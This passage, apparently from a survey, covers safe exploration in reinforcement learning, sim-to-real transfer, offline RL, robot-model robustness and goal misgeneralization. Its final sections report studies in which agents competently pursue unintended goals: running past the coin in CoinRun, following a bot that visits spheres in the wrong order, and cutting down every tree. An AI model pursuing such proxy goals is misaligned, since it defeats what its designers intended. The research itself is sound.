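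For example, suppose the robot's motor is at 70 degrees and its limit is 100. Over the next minute, full wheel power would add 40 degrees and full brush power would add 20, so g = (40, 20). The policy outputs (1, 0.5), which would bring the motor to 120 degrees. The excess of 20 divided by g·g = 2,000 is 0.01, so the layer subtracts 0.01 × (40, 20) and the robot acts with (0.6, 0.3). The predicted temperature is then exactly 100.

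A safety layer that predicts only one step ahead may correct an action too late. In the braking test, the robot needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 53 cm/s. If it chooses ten actions a second, it has to start braking 17 steps before it must be at rest.

### Backup policies and learned reversibility

A backup policy can deal with such cases because it keeps control for many steps. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential versions. In Leave No Trace (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns a task policy and a reset policy together. The reset policy takes over when its value estimate indicates that the agent may be unable to get back from where it is heading. In Recovery RL (2021), a second network estimates the risk of breaking a constraint, and a recovery policy takes over when the risk passes a threshold.

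In both methods the switch depends on a learned estimate, which is least reliable when the agent has had little experience.

Other methods try to learn directly whether an action can be undone. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a network, without human labels, to score how consistently one state comes before another. In recordings of an office, vases are always whole before they are broken, which gives a score of 1. The robot visits the kitchen before the hallway about as often as after it, which gives a score of about 0.5, and the method treats such changes as reversible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object in *Learning to Undo* that the score depends on how the agent happened to behave. If the robot always makes its rounds clockwise, the hallway may always follow the kitchen, and moving between them will look irreversible.

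Sorstkins and colleagues instead keep a running estimate, for every state and action, of how often the agent gets back to that state within K steps. The agent loses reward for actions with a low estimate. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back in its previous state. The method reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent in the grid world with a cliff, and reduced illegal actions by at least as much in a simulated taxi task. Tests with parts of the method removed showed that putting the agent back mattered most. This limits what the results imply for robots, which can't be returned to their previous state after a fall. The running estimate also needs examples of failure. If it starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, a single fall lowers it only to 0.9.

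### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combined a backup policy with a learned model of the environment in an algorithm called SOOPER. The task is a constrained Markov decision process, and the agent has to stay within a cost budget in every training episode. The agent begins with a prior policy, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data, that is cautious and safe but not very good at the task.

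**The pessimistic cost estimate.** SOOPER learns a model that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each prediction. Ideally, the agent would work out the cost of the prior policy under the worst model that still fits the data, but that calculation is intractable. It uses an upper bound instead:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λσ(sₜ, aₜ))].

This is the predicted cost of taking action a now and following the prior policy afterwards, plus a penalty for every step on which the model's prediction is uncertain.

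**The switching rule.** Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to the discounted estimate for what would follow. If the total is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over until the episode ends. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 12, and the model predicts a further cost of 6. In a familiar corridor the surcharge might be 4, for a total of 22, and the agent goes ahead. In an unfamiliar one the surcharge might be 9, which makes 27, so the prior policy takes over. Once the agent has collected more data near the second corridor, the surcharge may fall to 5. The total is then 23 and the corridor is open. (The example leaves out discounting.)

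**Optimistic planning.** The agent improves its policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. An imagined episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand over control, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely do better. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it collects the data that will lower the surcharge. Because the budget affects training only through these early endings, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

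Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Before each action, the agent checks that it could hand over to the prior policy afterwards and still keep the expected cost within the budget. If a check fails, the prior policy therefore takes over from a position that the previous check covered. They also proved that regret over N episodes grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the agent can learn from its data. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, provided Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N.

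The proofs assume that:

- random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution;
- the environment's response, the reward and the cost change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants;
- the true response has a known bound on its irregularity, and the model's error bars contain it everywhere;
- the prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best safe policy would.

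The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so it still permits a rare disaster. The uncertainty penalty that the proof requires can also be very large. If each step costs at most 1, γ = 0.99, the state has four dimensions, the error bars are two standard deviations wide and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then λ can be about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.01 on a single step would then add 59 to the cost estimate, when the largest possible discounted cost is 100. The experiments treated λ as an adjustable setting. On a pole-balancing task, larger values kept the agent within its cost limit more reliably but reduced its reward.

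In simulation, the prior policies trained with one set of physical properties, and SOOPER then learned with another. It stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, which included a Safety Gym navigation task and a simulated race car. No other method that stayed within the budget earned clearly more reward. The costs are averages over batches of 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the experimenters added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although such errors violate the assumption about noise. In a navigation task with the target halved in size, a hand-written backup that only braked was also safe, but the agent learned more slowly with it than with a prior policy that could already navigate.

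The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that chose 60 actions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little. Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the cost again stayed within the budget. These tests are better evidence than simulation alone, but they used one small car in one arena, with a reset after every episode.

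### The falls that remain

Daneshmand and colleagues did not guarantee safety and instead counted how often a walking robot fell. In SafeExplorer, a recovery controller takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt strays too far from normal, and tries to bring it upright. The training data then include actions from both the learned policy and the recovery controller, and a standard update would treat them all as the policy's own. SafeExplorer updates the policy only from the steps on which the policy was in control. A separate term trains it to copy the recovery controller, but only from successful rescues.

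A simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, fell 17,458 times during training with PPO and no recovery controller. With SafeExplorer, it fell 830 times on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 216. Training took the equivalent of 44 hours of robot time, so the robot fell about once every three minutes with SafeExplorer, compared with once every nine seconds with PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues also replayed the recovery controller from each of the 94,212 occasions in one run when the robot had left the safe region, and it prevented a fall in 97.0 percent of them. At this rate, a fall becomes more likely than not by the 23rd occasion.

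Training the recovery controller caused another 5,469 falls. Including them lowers the reduction in falls from 21-fold to 2.8-fold. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that this training can be done in a simulator or a protective rig, and that one controller can serve many later runs. If 40 runs share it, the reduction is 18-fold. A poor controller can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, two inadequate controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and ruined the learning of the task, so Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a controller's catch rate before using it.

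Cost budgets did worse on the Go1. With a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, Constrained Policy Optimization settled at 0.96 falls per episode, and the robot fell 37,364 times, more than twice as often as with PPO. SafeExplorer still relied on its rescue controller for about 5 percent of steps at the end of training, and the controller is meant to stay on afterward.

### What the guarantees assume

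People who work on these methods mostly defend the assumptions as unavoidable. Sui and colleagues call the problem "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions, since an agent that knows nothing can't choose even its first action safely. That argument is hard to fault, but it is still unclear how much a designer has to know and whether anyone can check that knowledge.

To start safely, SafeMDP needs only one safe state in which the agent can stay put, and no backup policy. This suits a rover, which can stand still, better than an aircraft. SOOPER needs much more, because it must start with a whole policy that is safe under every plausible model. Wendl and colleagues argue that designers can already produce such policies from simulators or recorded data by training them to be pessimistic. In their tests, SOOPER reached similar final performance from three prior policies with different degrees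 of caution.

Sui and colleagues point out that when there are finitely many settings and the kernel is flexible enough, every function meets the smoothness requirement of bounded irregularity. They also note that SafeOpt can work without L by relying on the Gaussian process's own error bars. But the proof still requires a number for the bound, and a function with a sudden jump may need a very large one. Setting the bound too low makes the error bars too narrow and gives a false assurance of safety, but the agent barely explores if the bound is high enough to allow for every possible jump.

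Calibration is the hardest assumption to check, because it matters most where the agent has no data. SOOPER's experiments measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice and mention techniques for correcting the uncertainty estimates afterwards. But networks that have all trained on dry floors may agree about a wet one and all be wrong. The switching rule would then apply only a small penalty for uncertainty and let the agent continue. Wendl and colleagues say the assumption of normally distributed noise can be relaxed to a broader class, and their tests with other disturbances support this. However, a changing environment is a harder problem than noise whose distribution stays the same.

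SafeOpt and SafeMDP have particular difficulty with change. For their proofs to work, both combine each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so the safe set never shrinks. Suppose the office robot has established that 53 cm/s is safe, and then someone waxes the floor, increasing the robot's braking distance by 30 percent. The robot now needs 58 cm to stop but has only 56.4 cm, so it hits the wall at a speed that is still in the safe set.

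Daneshmand and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the robot moves, and they aim for as few falls as possible. If even one fall is unacceptable, they suggest learning from recorded data alone. This avoids new falls, but collecting the data may have caused some, and the range of situations it covers limits how good the policy can be.

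## Learning from simulators and recorded data, 2017 to 2026

The four-legged robot that fell 17,458 times while training with PPO did so in a simulator, so the falls caused no physical damage. Training in a simulator is the most common way to avoid dangerous exploration. Developers of language-model agents use isolated computers for the same purpose. A developer can also train an agent on records of what people or older policies did, which requires no exploration. With either method, the agent starts work in the real world with experience from somewhere else, so the developer avoids dangerous exploration but introduces a distribution shift.

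### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between a simulator and the real system it models. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) described several causes in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Some of the simulator's settings, such as friction, may be wrong, and it may leave out physical effects such as slack between gears, wear, or parts that bend. Its images also lack the richness and noise of real camera images. Engineers can measure the robot and adjust the settings until simulated and real movements match, but this takes a long time, and no setting can make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

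Domain randomization replaces the single accurate simulator with a great many inaccurate ones. If they vary enough, the real world may look to the network like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues used the method to train a network that locates an object on a table:

1. The program puts the object on a simulated table, along with up to ten other objects that the network has to ignore.
2. It gives every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern, without trying to look realistic.
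3. It changes the number and position of the lights. It also moves the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around its approximate real position, and slightly changes its angle and field of view.
4. It renders an image, and the network learns to output the object's coordinates, which the simulator knows exactly.
5. After many thousands of such images, the network goes to work on real ones with no further training.

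On 480 webcam images of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the trained networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. When training did not include extra objects, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

A policy also has to cope with differences in how the world responds to its actions. In the braking test, the office robot's fastest safe speed was 53 cm/s. If the robot learns the task in a simulator that varies the floor's grip between 0.7 and 1.3 times the measured value, a policy that uses one speed on every floor can go no faster than 45 cm/s, because braking distance is inversely proportional to grip. At that speed, the robot would also stop in time on the waxed floor that lengthened its braking distance by 30 percent. An oily floor with half the normal grip is outside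 the training range. There the robot would need 65 cm to stop but have only 56.4 cm, so it would hit the wall. A policy with a memory could do better, because it could brake lightly first, judge the grip and then choose its speed.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy with memory entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one required orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one turn or completed 50 turns. In each training episode, the researchers varied the block's size by up to 5 percent, friction by up to 30 percent, and the weight of the block and of the hand's parts by up to 50 percent. They also varied gravity and the strength of the motors. They delayed actions, briefly hid position markers and pushed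 the block with small random forces to approximate effects that the simulator lacked.

With all this variation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn the task, compared with about 3 years when nothing varied. Training took 50 hours of computing time instead of an hour and a half.

In simulation, the median trial reached the maximum of 50 turns. On the real hand, ten trials of each policy gave these results:

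| What varied in training | Median number of turns in a row |
|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except errors in the measured positions | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical properties such as friction | 2 |
| Everything except the stand-ins for missing effects | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The best policy's ten trials ranged from 1 to 50 turns, so its median could easily have been several turns higher or lower. But the difference between varying everything and varying nothing is too large to be luck. Memory also helped, since a policy without it had a median of 3.5 turns. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, its internal state could be used to predict correctly, in 80 percent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

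In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of ranges, which people had previously set by hand. Their program starts with a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. It then repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The program widens the range if the policy does well enough on average and narrows it if the policy does badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², although the real hand would only experience 9.8.

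With equal training time on the block task, the policy with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 turns on the real hand, compared with 1 for the policy with hand-chosen ranges. Much longer training raised the median with automatic ranges to 42.

Solving the Rubik's cube was harder. A standard program worked out the moves, and the hand only had to carry them out. The full sequence took 43 steps, made up of 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. If steps fail independently, a 20 percent success rate for the full sequence corresponds to about 96 percent per step. The policy got the angles of the cube's faces from sensors inside the cube. When it had to rely on cameras for those angles, it got at least halfway in two trials and never finished.

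### What randomization leaves out

Akkaya and colleagues also put the 2018 policy back on the hand. It now managed a median of 2 turns, down from 13, although its median in simulation was still 50. Engineers had since changed the simulator and the hand, including the rubber on its fingertips, and the researchers presumed that these changes were the reason. The original success had therefore depended partly on months of matching the simulation to one hand.

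Randomization can vary only what the simulator contains. In 2018, the real hand sometimes got stuck when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand did not have. The researchers also tried a ball but never got more than a few turns in a row, perhaps because they had not varied any of the settings that affect rolling. They did not give the policy data from the fingertip touch sensors, because the readings depend on factors such as air pressure and temperature and would have been hard to simulate.

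Wide variation helps with some changes that nobody simulated. The 2019 policy still managed several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or strapped some of its fingers together, though they did not measure how well it did. The limits of this robustness are hard to know in advance.

### Why untried actions look good

Some tasks have no trustworthy simulator. A half-trained policy can't safely be tried on patients, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that in medicine it may be possible to learn only from the treatment histories of past patients. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from recorded data, without acting in the environment. Unlike copying, it aims to do better than whoever produced the records. For example, a cooking robot with recordings of an onion and meat soup and of a carrot and cucumber soup might work out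 how to make one with onions and carrots.

To do better than the recorded behavior, the policy has to act differently from it, which creates a distribution shift. The learner has to estimate what would have happened under actions that nobody took. It also can't discover anything good that lies entirely outside the data.

Q-learning answers these questions badly. For each recorded step, it moves its estimate toward the target

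r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there, including those that never occur in the data. The network has to guess what those are worth, and the maximum picks out whichever guess is too high by the most.

Suppose there are ten untried actions, each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All ten estimates fall below zero in only one of 1,024 cases, and the highest estimate averages about 1.5. With 100 untried actions, it averages about 2.5. This overestimate then becomes part of the target for the previous step. If estimates at every state vary in the same way around values that are already too high, the errors accumulate, and with ten actions and γ = 0.99 the overestimate approaches 150.

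An agent that can act will correct an overestimate of an action's value. It tries the action, gets less reward than it estimated and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that the overestimate can be useful to such an agent because it leads the agent to explore uncertain regions, much as the UCB bonus does. An agent that learns only from records never tries the action, so the error remains.

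Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without choosing the actions itself, on a simulated one-legged robot with a standard algorithm called DDPG. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same data at the same time, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The offline agent did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from an expert, and the offline agent soon switched to actions the expert had not taken. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

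### Staying near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), limits the policy to actions that resemble recorded ones. One network learns to propose actions like those in the data for a given state. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. BCQ copies the recorded behavior when it uses a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the adjustment range grow.

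In its developers' tests, BCQ always did at least as well as the policy that had collected the data. It did much better than an expert that acted randomly 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise, because it could separate good actions from bad. When no errors were deliberately added to the expert's actions, plain copying did best. A policy that stays near the data can improve on it only to a limited extent, and *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had produced all the data, the existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

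### Lowering unsupported estimates

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy free to choose any action but lowered the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. Their method, CQL, trains the value estimates to minimise

α(E_π[Q] − E_data[Q]) + ½E[(Q − target)²].

The second term is the usual Q-learning error. In the first, E_π averages over the actions that the new policy would choose and E_data over the recorded ones. This term lowers the estimates for actions that the policy favours more than the data do and raises the others. If the estimates are stored in a table, each update gives

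Q = target − α(π/β − 1),

where π is how often the new policy takes the action in that state and β is how often the data contain it.

Suppose the office robot's brush is worth 8 on crumbs and its suction 10, but the records show the brush used in 90 percent of cases and suction in 10 percent. A new policy uses each tool half the time. If we ignore later steps and set α = 1, the method estimates about 8.4 for the brush and 6 for suction. The policy's estimated value is then 7.2, below its true value of 9, so the method has avoided overestimating it. But the robot now wrongly prefers the brush. With α = 0.1, the estimates are about 8.0 and 9.6, and the robot correctly prefers suction. If α is too small, though, overestimates can return.

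Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The proof covers tables and some simpler kinds of network, but not deep networks in general. The result also held in three tests with the one-legged robot, where CQL underestimated the policy's return by 7 to 43 points. A common precaution, taking the lowest estimate from 20 networks, still overestimated the return by about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

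On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, CQL scored 110.5 with the one-legged robot when the data mixed random and expert behaviour, and no other method scored above 11.1. When the data came from a single policy, CQL was at best slightly ahead of earlier methods in most cases. On three of four robot-hand tasks with few human demonstrations, it scored below 10, still better than the earlier offline methods.

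Excessive caution remains a problem. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses it by calculating each target from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one. This brings the estimates closer to the true value of the policy that produced the data. Kim and Oh report that the resulting policies perform at least as well as that policy and consistently better than earlier single-step methods.

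### Robot models under changed conditions

BCQ and CQL deal with actions that are missing from the data, but a deployed policy can also encounter situations that are missing from it. Researchers have extensively tested how such situations affect vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots.

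*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but varies the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. It can move the camera up to twice as far away, move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turn it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), success rates in these tests fell from over 90 percent to below 30 percent when the camera changed. The networks trained by Tobin and colleagues had worked with a real camera, but they had to handle position errors of only a few centimetres.

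Newer models do better, though not reliably. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six of them on the same kinds of changes, except wording. They averaged 58 percent success when the camera changed and 60 percent when the robot did. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which scored highest under normal conditions, averaged 74 percent under changed conditions and only 40 percent with a changed camera. OpenPI scored lower than several others under normal conditions but was the most robust, averaging 85 percent under changed conditions. Choosing by normal scores alone would therefore have meant picking the wrong model for a workshop where people move the equipment.

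A model can also be very robust to some changes and fragile to others. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model's success rate fell by at most 1.6 percentage points when the lighting, background or sensor noise changed, but by 78.8 points, to 9.8 percent, when the camera changed. Its policy learns to turn positions in the image into movements, and after the camera moves, the same position in the image corresponds to a different place on the table.

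### Practising on real robots

A robot can learn about its real working conditions by continuing reinforcement learning in them, as in SOOPER, which started from a policy trained in a simulator. But the robot then has to explore safely again, and *BEE* (2026) describes unrestricted exploration on real robots as far too costly. Recent projects therefore have a person watch the robot and intervene when needed.

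In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robots learned four real tasks by trial and error, while a model judged their progress and supplied the reward. Success rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent within 200 episodes. When people also guided the exploration, the robots learned about 50 percent more efficiently and reached up to 100 percent success. Two hundred episodes is far less practice than the robot hand's 13,000 years. It was probably enough partly because the policy already succeeded in nearly a third of its attempts at the start, so it did not have to discover the task through random movements.

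In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) let people physically correct a robot and turned those corrections into short spoken-style commands that it could also learn from. After 101 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded every time on three real tasks. On a longer job with 12 consecutive operations, it succeeded half the time. If failures are independent, that is about 94 percent success per operation, so a robot that seems dependable on single tasks may still need frequent help over a working day.

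A humanoid robot with many joints is difficult to steer, and *ROVE* (2026) points out that people who take over to correct one often hesitate or make mistakes. A robot that copies these corrections will learn the flaws too. ROVE instead trains a value function on both good and bad experience and uses it to extract a better policy.

BEE learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each dimension. If people always lower the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways by different amounts, the policy has to stay close to the predicted height but can experiment more sideways. BEE averaged 91.2 percent success over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two other methods that had the same amount of practice data. It also needed the fewest interventions on all three real tasks.

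## 2018 to 2026: how agents fail when the environment changes

A robot policy that fails when someone moves the camera must have learned something other than the task, but its success rate doesn't show what. Researchers have worked out what agents learn instead mostly by testing simpler agents, changing one feature of the environment at a time.

### Memorising the levels

In 2018, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the same levels used for training, so an agent that had memorised a level looked the same as one that had learned to play. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to distinguish the two. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward.

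A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and trained one agent on a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played levels it had never seen. The table gives success rates in percent for two kinds of network.

| Training levels | Small network, practised levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
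|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

Of the small networks, the one trained on 100 levels scored highest on practised levels and lowest on new ones, so a designer who tested only on practised levels would choose it. The same program generated all the levels, so agents can fail this way even when the game doesn't change. In a maze game that needed memory, the gap between practised and new mazes was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeated the test on a larger set of games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

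Cobbe and colleagues also tried to make agents trained on 500 levels do better on new ones. Standard precautions against memorising, such as covering random parts of the image, helped. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more, probably because it then saw more of each level. But random moves do little harm only where a fatal one just ends the episode, as in CoinRun.

### Copying the wrong cue

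More training data does not correct for a misleading cue that appears in all of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by copying a person. The misleading cue is a dashboard light, visible to the network's camera, that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a driver who brakes once a minute for two seconds, and it makes ten decisions a second. The rule "brake if the dashboard brake light is on" then matches the driver on 598 of every 600 decisions, or 99.7 percent. It is wrong only at the first step of braking, when the light is still off, and at the first step after the driver lets go. More recordings of the same driver would give it the same score. But once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network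 following the rule never brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to rely on the road.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three video games by adding the expert's previous action to what the network saw. In the games, this was a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks that saw it needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, yet it scored fewer points when it played.

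The paper also cites a driving simulation by other researchers, in which one network received the car's recent path as input and another did not. The network given the path predicted the expert's actions better but drove only about half as far, and it needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3 for the other. It also had about twice as many collisions, although those counts varied widely.

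Their remedy trains a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random subset on each training example. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and each gives a candidate policy. The program then has to find which subset contains the true causes of the expert's actions. One way is to ask the expert about the situations where the candidates disagree most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. The other is to let the candidates act and favour those that earn the most reward. The second method is a form of exploration, and on a real road the candidates would include the policy that never brakes.

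Neither method helps if the true cause is missing from the inputs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that practical remedies for causal confusion implicitly assume it is present. If the driver braked because of a siren and the network has no microphone, no subset of the network's inputs includes the siren.

Reinforcement learning is also prone to this problem when the reward is learned. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a program learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of attempts. The program relied on the wrong features even when it had many choices to learn from.

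### Equal in testing, different in use

A policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the road can get almost the same score on recorded driving, so the score doesn't determine which one training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one test, they trained a classifier of eye photographs several times, changing only the random seed. The models performed about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

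If every spill in the training office is both dark and shiny, a detector of dark patches and a detector of shiny patches both score 100 percent there. In another office, which has dark rugs and spilled water, the dark-patch detector sends the robot to mop the rugs and misses the water, while the shiny-patch detector gets everything right. The divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound measures this kind of disagreement.

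*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) turned this into a diagnostic method. It trains a set of models to match each other on the training distribution but behave differently outside it. The more such models it finds, the further the data is from determining a single answer. Scores on familiar data are therefore an unreliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar conditions, and a high score in one unfamiliar place may be luck. For example, the detector of shiny patches did well in the second office but would fail in a third one with polished floors.

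### Competent at the wrong task

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got around the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

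This is goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The agents that ran into lava after DeepMind shifted it by a square failed differently, because they were no longer competent. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a faulty reward, since the reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted and the agents earned little of it in the test.

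Varied training levels made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. An agent that ignored the coin completely could have lost at most 2 percent of its training reward this way, so even a weak incentive was enough. (Other researchers have since let a CoinRun agent ask for help.)

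Varied training helped less in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was, much as Hubinger had feared for an agent trained to follow a green arrow. Langosco and colleagues then moved the cheese around within a region near the corner during training. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The games differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a few examples from the whole range can help more than many from a narrow part of it.

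Goal misgeneralization occurs only when the training environment is varied enough for an agent to become skilled. An agent that has memorised 100 levels fails a third of new ones, wherever the coin is. Training on thousands of levels fixes that, but if the coin is at the end of every level, the agent can learn to reach the end skilfully even when the coin is elsewhere.

An agent that stays capable when its environment changes can do worse than one that simply fails. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which loses little reward in this game. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent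 followed that bot through the whole course and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included the penalties.

In another of their experiments, the agent's own progress created the new situation. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left, and it learned continuously, without resets. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow from zero, it cut them all down, and further learning could not bring them back.

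### Does the agent have a goal?

One could object that such behaviour doesn't justify the word "goal". The CoinRun policy maps pixels to button presses, and running to the right could be just a habit.

Shah and colleagues reply that their definition does not require the network to have desires or to represent a goal. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing some task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent's behaviour in a new setting fits some goal other than the intended one and the agent is still capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well.

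Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a path came from an agent pursuing some reward or from a fixed mechanism. The test averages over many possible rewards for the first explanation and many possible mechanisms for the second. In a small grid world, it gave a probability of over 99.9 percent that an agent produced a path leading competently to the goal's old position, and about 7 percent for the path of a policy that got stuck from a new starting point. The test requires a list of possible rewards with a probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

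The reply answers the charge of mind-reading, but in practice several goals can still fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it. The training algorithm also includes a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward each situation will lead to. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run. Calling "move right" the agent's goal is useful for predicting what it will do next, but it would be a mistake to assume that the whole system has one goal.

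### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten examples that each required asking for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When then given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" even though the sum has no unknowns.

Three studies from 2026 examined what happens when language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning in one setting and used in another. All three used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the strongest models.

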